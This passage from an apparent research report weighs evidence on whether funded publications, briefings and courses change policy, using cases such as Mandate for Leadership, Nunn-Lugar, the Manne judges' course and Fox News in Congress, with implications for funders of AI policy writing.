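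Jack Kemp, a Republican congressman whom Wanniski had won over, sponsored a bill with Senator William Roth to cut income tax rates by about 30% over three years. Ronald Reagan campaigned on the plan in 1980, and Congress passed a slightly smaller version in 1981. The distinctive idea appeared in politics after the journal published it, but by Wanniski's own account, Laffer had already drawn the curve for Dick Cheney, then an aide to President Gerald Ford, in December 1974. The Wall Street Journal, with well over a million readers, also promoted the argument for years. Kemp would have found an audience for tax cuts in those years without any theory, since inflation was pushing taxpayers into higher tax brackets and Californians voted in 1978 to limit property taxes.

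Kristol gave some support to Stigler's view of why politicians adopt ideas. He wrote in The Public Interest in 1995 that he had not been certain of the economic merits of supply-side economics but had quickly seen its political possibilities. The journal probably helped make tax cuts respectable among conservatives who had worried about deficits, but it is much harder to argue that Congress would have left tax rates alone without it.

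### Heritage and the counting of recommendations

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, wrote directly for officials. The brewer Joseph Coors gave $250,000 to start it in 1973, and the heir Richard Mellon Scaife soon became a larger donor. In 1980 its staff organised a few hundred contributors, including congressional aides and former officials, to write a plan for each part of the government. *Mandate for Leadership*, the resulting book, had about 1,100 pages and some 2,000 recommendations. Heritage delivered it to Reagan's transition team shortly after the election, and Heritage says Reagan gave copies to his cabinet.

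Heritage counted about 60% of the recommendations in *Mandate for Leadership*, or roughly 1,200 proposals, as adopted or begun within a year. The book cannot be credited with all of them, because Reagan had campaigned on lower taxes, higher defence spending and less regulation before it existed. Its contributors also knew what conservatives in Congress already wanted, and many of their recommendations were therefore forecasts as well as advice.

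Heritage's count of 1,200 successes may include many policies that the administration would have adopted without the book. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 of them repeated Reagan's promises or matched plans that agencies already had. That leaves 300, or 15% of the recommendations. If a conservative administration would have adopted half of those anyway, the book accounts for 150, or 7.5%. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Heritage's count has no comparison group that would reveal them.

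Counts like this also give a change to a form the same weight as a change to the tax system, and they depend on a generous definition of success. In 2018 Heritage announced that the Trump administration had embraced 64% of its 334 recommendations after a year. That figure included measures that appeared in a budget proposal, which Congress can ignore, and measures still under consideration.

Staffing is the strongest rival explanation in this case. Several contributors took jobs in the Reagan administration, including the book's editor, Charles Heatherly, who went to the Department of Education. An official who carries out a recommendation he helped write did not learn it from the book. *Mandate* may still have mattered to appointees who arrived with broad convictions but little knowledge of their departments, because it listed rules to change. If so, the book would mostly have affected the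 speed and detail of policy changes, which a count of adopted recommendations does not measure.

### The research behind Nunn-Lugar

We can follow the steps in the Nunn-Lugar case almost day by day. In December 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States agreed to pay for securing and destroying Soviet nuclear weapons under a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. By 2009 the programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), a review commissioned by the grantmaker later called Open Philanthropy, collected the participants' recollections and the main histories.

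The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, had paid for research and meetings on nuclear danger since 1983. It funded a Harvard study by Ashton Carter and colleagues, *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (1991), which warned that control of Soviet nuclear weapons could break down if the country collapsed. The MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution $5 million over five years from 1989 for related work. Soskis did not arrive at a total for either foundation. Much of the money paid for contact between people as well as research. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) describes its grants of the early 1990s as a way to bring high-level experts together.

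| Date in 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | After a failed coup, Nunn visits Moscow and returns convinced that America must help to control the weapons |
| Late October to mid-November | Four Soviet visitors, including a deputy minister, ask Washington for help |
| 13 November | Nunn and Representative Les Aspin withdraw a broader aid proposal for lack of support |
| 19 November | Carter briefs Nunn and Lugar, then begins drafting a bill with their aides |
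| 21 November | Carter repeats the briefing at a breakfast for 16 senators |
| 22 November | Nunn and Lugar argue for the bill in The Washington Post |
| 25 November | The Senate approves $500 million by 86 votes to 8 |
| 12 December | President George H. W. Bush signs the law |

Some of the histories that Soskis read treat the failed Aspin proposal as a scientific control, because a similar bill succeeded within two weeks of its withdrawal. But nobody can attribute the whole reversal to Carter's research, because other things had also changed. Lugar had joined as a Republican sponsor, the Soviet visitors had made their appeal, and the new bill concentrated on weapons, while the old one had also offered humanitarian aid. Nunn said in a later speech that he and Lugar had agreed from the beginning, and he thought this was why the programme had such support in Congress.

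The evidence of changed votes is strongest for Carter's briefings. Nunn and Lugar wrote that their colleagues, once they knew Carter's analysis, agreed that hostility to aiding the Soviets mattered far less than the danger. Several senators who had opposed the earlier proposal changed their position. Carter recalled that before the meetings he and his colleagues had "the study but not yet the audience". David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, provided the audience by inviting Carter to meet Nunn, which he could do because Carnegie had been bringing senators and scholars together for years. The Lugar Center's *Lugar attends Pentagon ceremony to mark 25th Nunn-Lugar anniversary* credits Carter's paper with convincing the senators, but also notes that he presented it in person.

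None of the recollections Soskis gathered describes a senator who changed a vote after reading only the study. But the briefings cannot explain the whole majority either. Even if the 16 guests and the two hosts all voted yes, at least 68 of the 86 votes came from senators who were not at the breakfast. Some may have heard the argument from colleagues or read the column in The Washington Post, and others may have trusted Nunn and Lugar on defence.

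Unlike a dinner invitation, the study gave Carter evidence about how the Soviet control system worked, and it gave the drafters options when they had only days to write a bill. A former member of Carter's Harvard centre told the political scientist Sara Kutchesfahani that without the study, Congress might have lacked content for its response. He added that the scholars would never have turned their ideas into law without Nunn, Lugar and Aspin. Soskis could not confirm how many of the study's proposals ended up in the bill.

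Nunn had worried about these weapons before he saw the research, and his staff were working on a similar plan. Soskis concluded that Congress might have passed such a law without the foundations' help, but almost certainly not as fast. A delay of months could have mattered a great deal while the Soviet state was breaking up. The scholars then gained more influence by taking government posts. William Perry of Stanford, who had worked with Carter, became President Bill Clinton's defense secretary, and Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for the programme.

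People close to the foundations tend to give them more credit. According to Open Philanthropy's (2014) notes of a conversation with Carl Robichaud, then a grantmaker at Carnegie, the programme began outside government and rested largely on research and pilot projects that foundations had funded. Robichaud has also stressed that nuclear grants are hard to evaluate because they affect policy only indirectly, according to the Wilson Center's summary of an interview with him.

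### The cases that nobody remembers

All five publications here are well known because they are associated with political victories or, in Encounter's case, a scandal. Few historians or retired officials discuss magazines and reports that policymakers ignored, so conclusions drawn from these cases may suffer from survivorship bias.

A few failures are documented. In the early 1950s the Ford Foundation gave $15 million to the Fund for the Republic, whose president, Robert Hutchins, used part of it to create the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in California in 1959. The centre had some success with its conferences on peace, but its most ambitious proposal, a new constitution for the United States, had no visible effect on government. Rexford Tugwell, a former adviser to Franklin Roosevelt, spent years there drafting it. The centre's magazine published a version in 1970, but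 Congress never took it up. Hutchins had money, time, distinguished writers and a magazine, as the successful patrons did.

The Congress for Cultural Freedom also funded a Spanish-language magazine, Cuadernos, from 1953 until it closed the magazine in 1965. Cuadernos had the same backer and purpose as Encounter but never gained comparable standing among Latin American intellectuals.

Foundations could reduce the bias by publishing reviews of all their policy grants, including the disappointing ones. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation came fairly close when it hired the consultants ORS Impact to evaluate its Nuclear Security Initiative, which made 128 grants worth $24.7 million over seven years. Their report, *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), drew on 35 interviews and 720 reports by grantees and programme officers. The initiative had set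 more than 100 policy targets, from treaties to agreements within NATO.

The evaluators concluded that Hewlett's grants helped secure Senate approval in 2010 of New START, a treaty with Russia that limits nuclear weapons, but did not claim they were the sole cause. They attributed this contribution mainly to coordinated campaigning. Before the initiative, organisations had often produced reports independently, whether or not policymakers were considering the issue, and the evaluators concluded that analysis alone was unlikely to change policy. This is consistent with the Nunn-Lugar case, where it took Hamburg, Nunn and Lugar to bring the study to the Senate.

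But the evaluation can't be used to estimate a success rate, because the evaluators chose not to judge the initiative as a success or failure and did not concentrate on policy victories. Programme officers had found that over 80% of the grants met their targets, but the evaluators doubted whether grantees had been candid, since admitting failure could cost them future funding. The interviews have a similar problem, since 26 of the 35 people interviewed were grantees, funders, advisers or Hewlett staff, by the evaluators' breakdown.

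The evaluators also preferred to look for smaller signs of progress. Grantees first described some work on US-China relations and NATO as stalled, but when questioned further they reported gains such as more of a shared language for discussing nuclear security. These gains may be real and may lead to agreements years later, but a funder who can always find smaller signs of progress cannot learn that a grant failed. Hewlett had kept one target, American ratification of the nuclear test-ban treaty, even after some of those involved thought the chance had passed.

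Other funders have spent more on the same field. The MacArthur Foundation gave roughly $100 million in nuclear grants between 2015 and 2020, then ended its main strategy. A foundation may leave a field for internal reasons, so its departure does not prove that the grants failed. Researchers have interviewed people on nuclear-policy grants to examine how the money affects their work, which is a separate question from whether governments act on that work.

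Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, has tried to learn from earlier philanthropists. *Philanthropy's success stories* reports that the organisation's staff found that most histories of philanthropy did not list specific cases in which foundations had or failed to have an impact. The staff then commissioned their own histories. The list in Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* includes studies of the passage of the Affordable Care Act, the campaign for same-sex marriage, the fall in the price of HIV drugs and the founding of two think tanks.

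Nearly all of these cases are causes that won or institutions that survived. Luke Muehlhauser's study of how new fields grow, also on the list, is a partial exception because it covers cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, which never became established sciences. Nobody drew the cases at random from everything foundations had funded. They are still useful for learning how a success happened, and a careful historian will record setbacks along the way.

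### What the five cases share

In each case the patron paid before anyone could know which decision the work might affect. The Institute of Economic Affairs was founded 24 years before Thatcher became prime minister, and Carnegie had funded work on nuclear danger for eight years before the Soviet collapse. The writers usually already had sympathetic readers close to power, whom they met at lunches, conferences and briefings. Some of the writers then took government jobs. In the economic and nuclear cases, existing policy was also visibly failing, so officials were looking for alternatives.

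On this evidence, print worked best as preparation. Allies could use its arguments and details when an opportunity came, and publishing made the writers worth inviting. The cases offer little sign that a magazine can win over officials who have no other connection with its writers. That may partly reflect what people record, since an official is more likely to remember meeting an author than reading an article.

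Even these shared features may not explain success. If nine in ten successful publications had friends in government, but nine in ten failures did too, a patron could not conclude that such friends help. Hutchins's centre, for instance, had plenty of money and connections. To find out which features matter, a researcher would have to collect failures as carefully as successes.

The same gap prevents anyone from calculating a success rate. Suppose that a researcher drew five subsidised publications at random and found that all five had changed policy. If the true success rate were 50%, the chance of that result would be

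0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

and if the true rate were 10%, it would be one in 100,000. Five random successes would therefore be strong evidence that such publications usually work. But when the researcher picks the five because they succeeded, the chance of seeing five successes is 100% whatever the true rate is, provided that at least five exist. Even if all five did change policy, they could be half of ten serious attempts or 1% of 500, and nobody has counted the attempts.

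## Natural experiments on ideas and officials

Histories of successful patrons lack a comparison group. But sometimes an accident of timing or geography exposes some people to an idea before similar people. Social scientists call this a natural experiment because they can compare the two groups even though nobody designed an experiment.

Four natural experiments bear on whether teaching or publishing changes what officials do, but only two of them measure officials' behavior. One follows American federal judges who took a course in economics, and the other follows members of Congress whose districts began to receive Fox News. The third study measures how news outlets and the public responded to a wording change at the Associated Press, and the fourth uses books to measure Karl Marx's reputation.

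### A course in economics for federal judges

The study of judges is the best evidence so far that funders can change official decisions. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) examined the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, which trained almost half of all federal judges between 1976 and 1999. The details and effect sizes below come from the October 2024 manuscript, whose abstract is nearly identical to the published article's.

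Henry Manne ran the institute through his Law and Economics Center, then at the University of Miami. The course taught judges to think about legal rules in terms of costs, benefits and incentives. Judges spent two or three weeks at a beachside hotel with their expenses paid and their families invited. They read economics textbooks and attended classes six days a week, sometimes from nine in the morning until ten at night. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson.

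Businesses and conservative foundations paid for much of this. The Intercept's *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative* cites a 1980 count of 105 corporate contributors, including Exxon, Ford and U.S. Steel, which regularly had cases before federal courts. Manne recalled that he asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, with a pitch that relied heavily on antitrust law, and all eleven paid within weeks.

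Manne controlled the curriculum, and the evidence does not suggest that donors dictated the lessons. He invited liberal economists but usually gave them safe subjects. Farrell (2018), in *Law and Economics*, quotes George Priest, a law professor who taught on the course, recalling that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". The donors seem to have relied on funding an organiser who shared their outlook and leaving the teaching to him.

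### Why the waiting list matters

Judges who attended the course were a little more likely to be Republican appointees than judges who never did, and their rulings and language were already following a different trend before they attended. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore have mixed the effect of the course with these existing differences.

Ash and colleagues instead compared judges who attended in different years. Manne invited every federal judge to apply and gave out places in order of application. From 1977 until the late 1980s, more judges applied than the course could take, so late applicants had to wait for another session. If two judges on the same court both wanted to attend, and one got a place in 1979 and the other in 1981, the second judge's behavior between those years shows roughly how the first would have behaved without the course.

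The calculation is a form of difference-in-differences. In simplified form:

outcome = judge's usual level + court's level that year + γ × attended

Here "attended" is 0 before a judge takes the course and 1 afterwards, and γ is the effect of the course. The judge's usual level accounts for fixed traits such as party and education. The court's level accounts for anything that affected all its judges in a given year, such as a new Supreme Court ruling. Courts mostly assign cases to judges at random, so trained judges should not have received different kinds of cases from their colleagues. According to the records, they sat on no more economics cases than before.

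First-come admission helps because the organisers could not pick judges who seemed ready to change their minds, and a judge who had just become more conservative could not count on getting in that year. The party of the appointing president did not predict when a judge attended, but older judges tended to go earlier.

### What changed in opinions, rulings and sentences

To see whether judges adopted the ideas, Ash and colleagues measured how close the language of the judges' written opinions was to eleven terms typical of economic analysis of law, such as "externalities", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". Few opinions contain these exact terms, so instead of counting them, the researchers used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, so "economics" is closer to "markets"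 than to "constitution". An opinion scores highly if its words are close to the economic terms, even if it uses none of them.

The table gives the main estimates. The 95% ranges follow from the standard errors that Ash and colleagues reported.

| Outcome | Estimated change after the course | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language, within about six years | 0.36 standard deviations | 0.10 to 0.61 |
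| Economic language, years before 1987 only | 0.47 standard deviations | 0.12 to 0.83 |
| Votes against labor and environmental agencies, within six years | 16 percentage points | 3 to 29 |
| Conservative votes in economic cases, within six years | 30 points | 5 to 56 |
| Conservative votes in economic cases, all years | 5 points | −9 to 19 |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison | 6 points | 1 to 12 |
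| Length of sentence | 20% | 0% to 43% |

Judges seem to have picked up the concepts of economics but not its data analysis. They used no more statistical terms than before. Their opinions also moved no closer to the language of law journals in general, so the judges did not simply start to sound more academic.

The effect on language was largest before 1987 and close to zero over the whole period. Judges in the 1990s had often already encountered economics in law school, so they learned less from the course. The effect on votes against agencies was more lasting, at about 17 percentage points across all years. That estimate deserves some caution because the average rate of votes against these agencies is 87% in the manuscript's summary table, so it could rise by only 13 points unless the judges who attended had started below average.

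The sentencing result is more surprising, because criminal law was not a major part of the course. Economists of that period argued that severe punishment could make up for a low chance of being caught, and judges may have applied the general lesson about incentives to sentencing. Friedman liked to open his lectures with the case for legalising recreational drugs, and this may have influenced the judges too. The increase in prison sentences was 8 points for other crimes, but smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero for drug crimes.

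Ash and colleagues also estimated how much the course contributed to the courts' move to the right. They took the 5-point effect on conservative votes and multiplied it by the 40% of appeals judges who attended:

0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02

Conservative voting rose by about 0.2 between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, so the course could explain a tenth of the rise. But the 5-point figure is uncertain. At the top of its range, the course would explain nearly 40% of the rise, and at the bottom, it would have slightly reduced conservative voting.

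Earlier drafts gave different numbers, some of which are still in circulation. According to The Intercept, the 2018 draft attributed 28–42% of the rise in judicial conservatism to the course. That draft put the effect on votes against agencies at about 5 points and the increase in sentence length at 7%, both well below the later estimates. It also reported that trained judges passed economic ideas on to colleagues who sat with them, but the later manuscript found little evidence of this. The abstract of Ash and colleagues' 2017 draft described economics training as a better predictor of decisions than party.

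The antitrust claim changed in a similar way. The abstract of Ash and colleagues' 2022 draft listed weaker antitrust enforcement among the effects of attendance, but the published abstract leaves it out. The later analysis had only about 100 antitrust cases from the years around attendance, and its results were mixed. So the evidence is weakest on antitrust, the subject Manne had stressed to his corporate donors.

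### Remaining doubts about the judges

The most serious problem is with the result on votes against agencies. In three of the four main versions of the analysis, judges had already begun to vote against agencies more often in the three years before they took the course. Some may have signed up because their views were changing. The earlier shift disappears under several reasonable adjustments, such as allowing each judge a separate trend, while the jump after the course remains. Ash and colleagues still conceded that they could not fully rule out that the judges' choice of when to attend affected the result.

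Other results depend on technical choices. When the comparison group includes judges who never attended, the language effect disappears, but the effects on agency votes and prison sentences remain. Counting every case equally, instead of giving each judge the same weight in each year, removes the effects on both language and agency votes. There are good reasons for the preferred choices, so the findings are not necessarily wrong, but a very robust effect would depend less on such choices.

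Even if the course caused all these changes, the lectures may not account for all of them. The center kept mailing material to judges and inviting them to further events. Republican appointees who attended became more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network, and new friends among law professors may have influenced which clerks judges hired to help draft their opinions. Funding only the reading list would not have provided these other sources of influence.

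This kind of influence is also not the same as corruption. One reader of Farrell's post pointed out that nobody would object if doctors attended a conference and then prescribed a better drug. Whether the judges' new rulings were better depends on whether the economics was right, which Ash and colleagues did not try to settle. They noted that a course based on more recent economics would be quite different.

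### How a course differs from a magazine

Two weeks of classes, at six days a week and eight hours a day, come to 96 hours. A subscriber who spends half an hour on each issue of a monthly magazine needs 16 years to reach the same total. If the effect on agency votes were proportional to time, which nobody has shown, a year's subscription would shift a judge's votes by

16 × 6/96 = 1 percentage point

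The standard error in the study of judges was nearly 7 points, so a study of the same size would almost certainly miss an effect this small.

Time is only part of the difference between the course and a magazine. Judges on the course could question the lecturers, and they studied alongside colleagues they respected. A magazine reader can skip an article that seems wrong or difficult. The course also drew authority from famous economists with reputations to protect, and a new magazine about AI would have to earn that kind of authority.

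Judges are also unusually free to act on a new idea because they hold office for life, and they decide cases in many fields they don't know well. Circuit Judge E. Grady Jolly praised the course for giving him "a sound theoretical and rational structure" for his decisions. A senator may value a good framework just as much but still has to consider voters, donors and party leaders. The results for judges are therefore better evidence of what intensive teaching can do under favourable conditions than of what a publication aimed at legislators would do.

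### Fox News and members of Congress

*The National News Media's Effect on Congress* (Clinton and Enamorado, 2014) examines whether Fox News influenced legislators. Fox News, a conservative cable channel, launched in October 1996 and spread as local cable companies agreed to carry it. By the end of 2000 it had reached nearly 20% of American towns. Clinton and Enamorado found no sign that it arrived first in districts with more conservative voters or representatives, so they could compare members whose districts received it with similar members whose districts did not.

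They measured how often each member of the House of Representatives voted with President Bill Clinton when he had taken a public position. Between 1996 and 1998, support for the president changed by almost the same amount in districts with and without Fox News. The estimated difference was −0.4 percentage points, with a 95% range from about −4 to +3, so it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Between 1998 and 2000, support on contested votes fell detectably more in districts with Fox News than in those without. The difference was 3.8 points where the channel had been available since 1998 and 4.1 points where it had arrived later.

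Clinton and Enamorado also ran a placebo test, checking whether the arrival of Fox News in 1998 predicted how members had changed between 1994 and 1996, before the channel existed. It did not, which is mildly reassuring, but the standard error was about 10 points, so the test could easily have missed a small difference that was already there.

Clinton and Enamorado concluded that members expected a more conservative electorate and adjusted their votes to protect themselves. Fox's arguments had probably not persuaded the members, since a representative in Washington could learn what Fox was broadcasting whether or not a cable company back home carried it. The difference between districts was in what constituents could watch. The channel did not noticeably change who won re-election, and newly elected members from Fox districts were no more conservative than other new members.

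A later article, *The Influence of News Media on Political Elites*, supports this reading. It found that Fox News moved both Republicans and Democrats in Congress towards the Republican position, but only in the last months before an election and only in districts with a sizable share of Republican voters. If the channel had persuaded the members themselves, they would have had no reason to wait for the campaign. In LSE's *Fox News pushes Democrats and Republicans to be more conservative* (2015), the same researchers said their analysis suggested that the channel influenced votes in Congress through voters.

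Few subsidised publications can use this route, because most have too few readers in any one district to worry a representative. A magazine as small as The Public Interest has to persuade officials or their staff directly, or supply arguments to a larger outlet that voters follow.

The Fox study's method also has a limit. If the channel had changed which issues the whole House discussed, members with and without Fox in their districts would have changed together, and the comparison would have missed the effect. A study of a free online magazine would have this problem because every office in Congress can read the magazine as soon as it launches.

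### A change of wording at the Associated Press

Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, studied a much lighter exposure than a course or a new television channel. In April 2013 the Associated Press, a news agency whose stories other outlets reprint, told its journalists to stop calling people "illegal immigrants". Some outlets had relied on the agency's copy far more than others, and Djourelova compared how the outlets' language changed after the ban, then used surveys to compare opinions in the areas they served.

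Outlets that reprinted more of the agency's copy cut their use of the phrase more. People exposed to the change through local media became less supportive of restrictive immigration policies. The shift was stronger among moderates and in places with few immigrants, and it did not extend to opinions on other issues.

In Djourelova's study, one supplier's choice of words seems to have spread through many outlets to the public. Patrons use a similar channel when they place reporters in newsrooms or offer free articles for reprinting. But readers of the agency's stories had not chosen a publication with a cause, and most of them probably never noticed the change in wording. Given what happened with Fox News, a change in public opinion might eventually influence Congress through voters, but the study does not measure whether any official spoke or voted differently.

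### Marx and the Russian Revolution

Influence can also run from politics to ideas. Marx is one of the most cited thinkers in the world. In *The Mainstreaming of Marx*, Magness and Makovi (2023) asked how much of his reputation came from the 1917 revolution that brought his followers to power in Russia, rather than from the persuasiveness of his writing.

The researchers had no ready comparison group for a single author like Marx, so they built one with a technique called synthetic control. A computer looks for a weighted mixture of other authors whose combined mentions followed the same path as Marx's before 1917. For example, the best mixture might be 60% of one author's mentions plus 40% of another's. The researchers then keep these weights fixed and follow the mixture after 1917. If Marx's mentions diverge from it, the gap is an estimate of the revolution's effect on them.

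Magness and Makovi counted mentions of Marx and more than 200 other authors in Google's collection of scanned books, then built a synthetic Marx from a weighted mix of the others. The mix was 52% Ferdinand Lassalle and 29% Johann Karl Rodbertus, both German socialists, and 12% Oscar Wilde, who wrote an essay on socialism. It tracked the real Marx closely from 1878 to 1916. By 1932, books mentioned the real Marx about three times as often as the synthetic one, which would mean that the Russian Revolution accounted for roughly two-thirds of his mentions that year.

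They then repeated the exercise for each of the other authors, none of whom had a revolution carried out in their name. Of the 193 for whom the method worked, only about nine diverged from their own mixtures by as much, relative to how well the mixture had fitted before 1917. This gives a p-value of 0.047, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result also held in a separate set of newspapers, and a false revolution date of 1889 produced no significant effect.

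The economic historian Joseph Francis has disputed nearly all of this. In *Should We Quantify Karl Marx?*, Francis (2024) argued that academic journals show Marx was already well known in the decade before 1917, that no mixture of other authors can stand in for him, and that counting names measures fame more than intellectual influence. Magness and Makovi (2024) replied in *In Defense of Synthetic Karl Marx* that he had misrepresented their findings and that his own journal counts were flawed. Francis (2025) then called the method inappropriate for the question in *From Synthetic Marx to Synthetic Kafka*, and Magness and Makovi (2025) said in *Synthetic Karl Marx and His Clumsy Critic* that their results remained significant in further tests.

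Francis is right that counting mentions of Marx cannot show whether anyone accepted his theories, since books that attack him count too. The count is still useful evidence of attention. The two sides may disagree less about Marx's earlier standing than their titles suggest. Magness and Makovi accepted that he had mattered in radical movements before 1917. Their table of eleven academic journals shows 198 mentions of him before that year, about the same as for the American reformer Henry George and a quarter as many as for Adam Smith.

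The study supports the reverse direction because none of Marx's books changed in 1917. He had been dead for 34 years, and most economists had rejected his theory of value. A military and political victory made people want to know what the victors believed, and newspapers that had rarely mentioned him rushed to explain his ideas. Much of his fame came after the revolution, so someone who looked only at the twentieth century could easily conclude that an already famous thinker had produced it.

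Ideas also influenced politics here, since Lenin and his colleagues had read Marx and acted partly on what they read. The Soviet state then became one of the largest patrons of publishing in history. It founded the Marx-Engels Institute in 1919, which began publishing a German edition of Marx's collected works in 1927. Subsidised publication may therefore have caused some of the later rise in mentions of him. But the first jump in mentions peaked in 1921, too early for that edition to have caused it.

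The same pattern could easily mislead funders of writing on AI. If an AI system causes a serious accident, officials will look for people who predicted it, and mentions of those writers will rise. Funders may then treat the mentions as proof that the writing influenced policy, even if the accident would have changed policy anyway. To avoid this mistake, funders would need to show that officials used the writing before the accident, or that offices with earlier access to it responded differently from the rest.

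### Intensity, audience and outcome

| Study | Exposure | Who was exposed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and colleagues | Two to three weeks of teaching | Judges themselves | Economic language up 0.36 standard deviations; votes against agencies up 16 points |
| Clinton and Enamorado | A television channel available every day | Constituents of House members | Members' support for the president down about 4 points |
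| Djourelova | One phrase removed from news stories | News outlets and their audiences | Outlets used the phrase less; support for restrictive immigration policy fell |
| Magness and Makovi | A revolution and the attention that followed | Authors of books | Mentions of Marx about three times as high by 1932 |

The estimates use different units, so they can't be ranked by size. Still, the largest change in officials' decisions came from the most intensive exposure, which reached the officials directly. This fits the Nunn-Lugar case, in which senators changed their positions after the researchers briefed them.

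The study of judges also offers some support for the idea that publications matter most on unfamiliar issues. Economic language rose more in the years when economic analysis of law was new, although the ranges for the two estimates overlap. AI policy is at a similar stage for many officials, which would favour publications that reach legislators before they have heard the main arguments elsewhere. A publication that starts after every committee has been briefed on AI may offer legislators little that is new.

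Researchers also need to measure officials' words and decisions separately. The course's effect on judges' language faded, but its effect on their votes against agencies did not. A researcher who tracked only vocabulary through the 1990s might have concluded that the course no longer mattered.

None of the four studies tests a small magazine that officials choose to read, so citing them in support of one is extrapolation. A patron could collect better evidence fairly cheaply. For example, if an organisation that offers AI briefings to congressional staff has too few places, it could admit offices in order of application and keep their application dates. Researchers could then compare the bills and letters from offices that got a place with those from offices still on the waiting list.

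## Studies of what funders do to the content they pay for

The donors to the judges' course seem to have got what they wanted by paying an organiser who already agreed with them. Other funders may change what their recipients write. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in writing about climate change, in comments on federal regulations and in think-tank work on nuclear weapons.

The hard part in each field is telling how much funders change what writers say, through instructions or the writers' own caution, and how much they choose writers who already agree with them.

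### Corporate money and writing about climate change

In *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2015), the sociologist Justin Farrell (not the Farrell who wrote about the judges' course) studied 164 organisations that promoted doubts about climate change. He collected the 40,785 texts they had published on the subject between 1993 and 2013, which total more than 39 million words. He used tax records to identify which groups had received money from the oil company ExxonMobil or from the Koch family's foundations, which are tied to the conglomerate Koch Industries.

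This was too much text to read, so Farrell used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. For example, "ice", "cycle" and "century" might form one group, or topic, and "plants", "growth" and "dioxide" another. The program treats each text as a mixture of topics, perhaps 60% of one and 40% of another, and the researcher works out what each topic is about. This let Farrell compare how much space funded and unfunded groups gave to each topic in each year.

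Some themes became more dominant among the funded groups, including the ideas that climate change is cyclical and that carbon dioxide has benefits, according to an account published by the World Economic Forum (2015). All 164 groups were already contrarian, so a preference for contrarians over mainstream scientists can't alone explain the difference. But the companies may have preferred a particular kind of contrarian.

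Farrell wrote that corporate funding "influences" what the groups produced, but a comparison of this kind cannot establish that. His other 2015 study describes the funding measure as recording whether a group received ExxonMobil or Koch money at any time in the 21 years, so an article written before a group's first grant could count as the work of a funded group. Many of the groups also had other corporate donors, so some of the "unfunded" ones were taking similar money from elsewhere, which would make the two sets look more alike than they should.

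A later study, *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, tried to link specific claims to specific donors, including funds that conceal where their money comes from. Matching the texts to the available funding records left 14 observations, too few to separate a donor's effect from other differences between think tanks.

Farrell's other results fit selection at least as well as steering. He mapped the ties between the 164 groups and 4,556 people, such as shared board members, and found that groups with ExxonMobil or Koch money were more central in the network, but the amount of money made no detectable difference. If the companies had been buying a service, larger payments should probably have bought more of it. The amount would matter less if funding simply reflected whether a group belonged to a circle of allies.

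In *The growth of climate change misinformation in US philanthropy*, Farrell (2019) counted how often people and organisations from the climate contrarian network appeared at the events, in the publications or on the board of the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of mostly right-leaning donors. Groups with corporate funding appeared more often. Donors could have used the events to find writers they liked, and writers could have learned the donors' preferences.

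### Comparing the groups' words with those of officials

Farrell also tried to measure whether the groups' language spread. His *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement* (2015) compares the same 40,785 texts with 1,930 documents from US presidents, 7,786 from the floor of Congress, and coverage in three newspapers. He gives the number of newspaper documents as 14,943 in one place and 22,608 in another.

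The method, latent semantic analysis, resembles the word embeddings in the study of judges, but it gives a list of numbers to each whole text. It then scores each pair of texts from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same mix of words). A simplified example uses two words only. One text mentions "warming" three times and "cost" four times, and another mentions "warming" four times and "cost" three times. The score is

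(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (√(3² + 4²) × √(4² + 3²)) = 24/25 = 0.96

The two texts are nearly identical by this measure, though one might argue that preventing warming is worth the cost and the other that it isn't.

Yearly similarity scores were highest for the newspapers, between 0.15 and 0.25. Similarity with the newspapers and with presidents rose over the period, but Farrell found no discernible growth in similarity with Congress. Groups with ExxonMobil or Koch money were closer to the newspapers than other groups. The difference was about as large as the general increase over seven years. He reported that comparison only for newspapers, so we don't know whether funded groups were also closer to what officials said.

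The scores measure how similar the vocabulary is in two sets of texts, so they can't establish who influenced whom. Farrell compared texts from the same year, so we don't know which came first. Newspapers may have borrowed from the groups, or the groups may have responded to the newspapers. Both also wrote about the same treaties, bills and storms. A reporter who quotes a think tank to refute it also raises the score. The presidential texts extend into the presidency of Barack Obama, who rejected these groups' conclusions, so some of the rise probably reflects shared subjects rather than agreement.

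For Congress, the lack of growth is weak evidence against influence. The groups may have persuaded a minority of members while the rest moved the other way, and an average over all speeches would hide that. They may also have succeeded by keeping bills off the floor, which would leave fewer speeches to compare.

### Corporate grants and comments on federal rules

The best attempt to trace the effect of funding on both content and government is a study of American regulation. Before a federal agency issues a rule, it must normally publish a draft, invite public comments and consider them. Companies comment, and so do charities and research groups, which an agency may trust more because they have nothing to sell.

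In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that promotes home ownership and credit for poor and minority families. The next year both commented on a draft rule about risky mortgages, objecting that large down payments would shut people out of home ownership. The grant may have encouraged Greenlining to comment, but the group already had strong reason to oppose large down payments because of its mission.

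Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, looked for this pattern in federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016. They identified about 980,000 comments that seemed to come from organisations and matched them to grants from foundations linked to large American companies. Their sample had 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that commented at least once.

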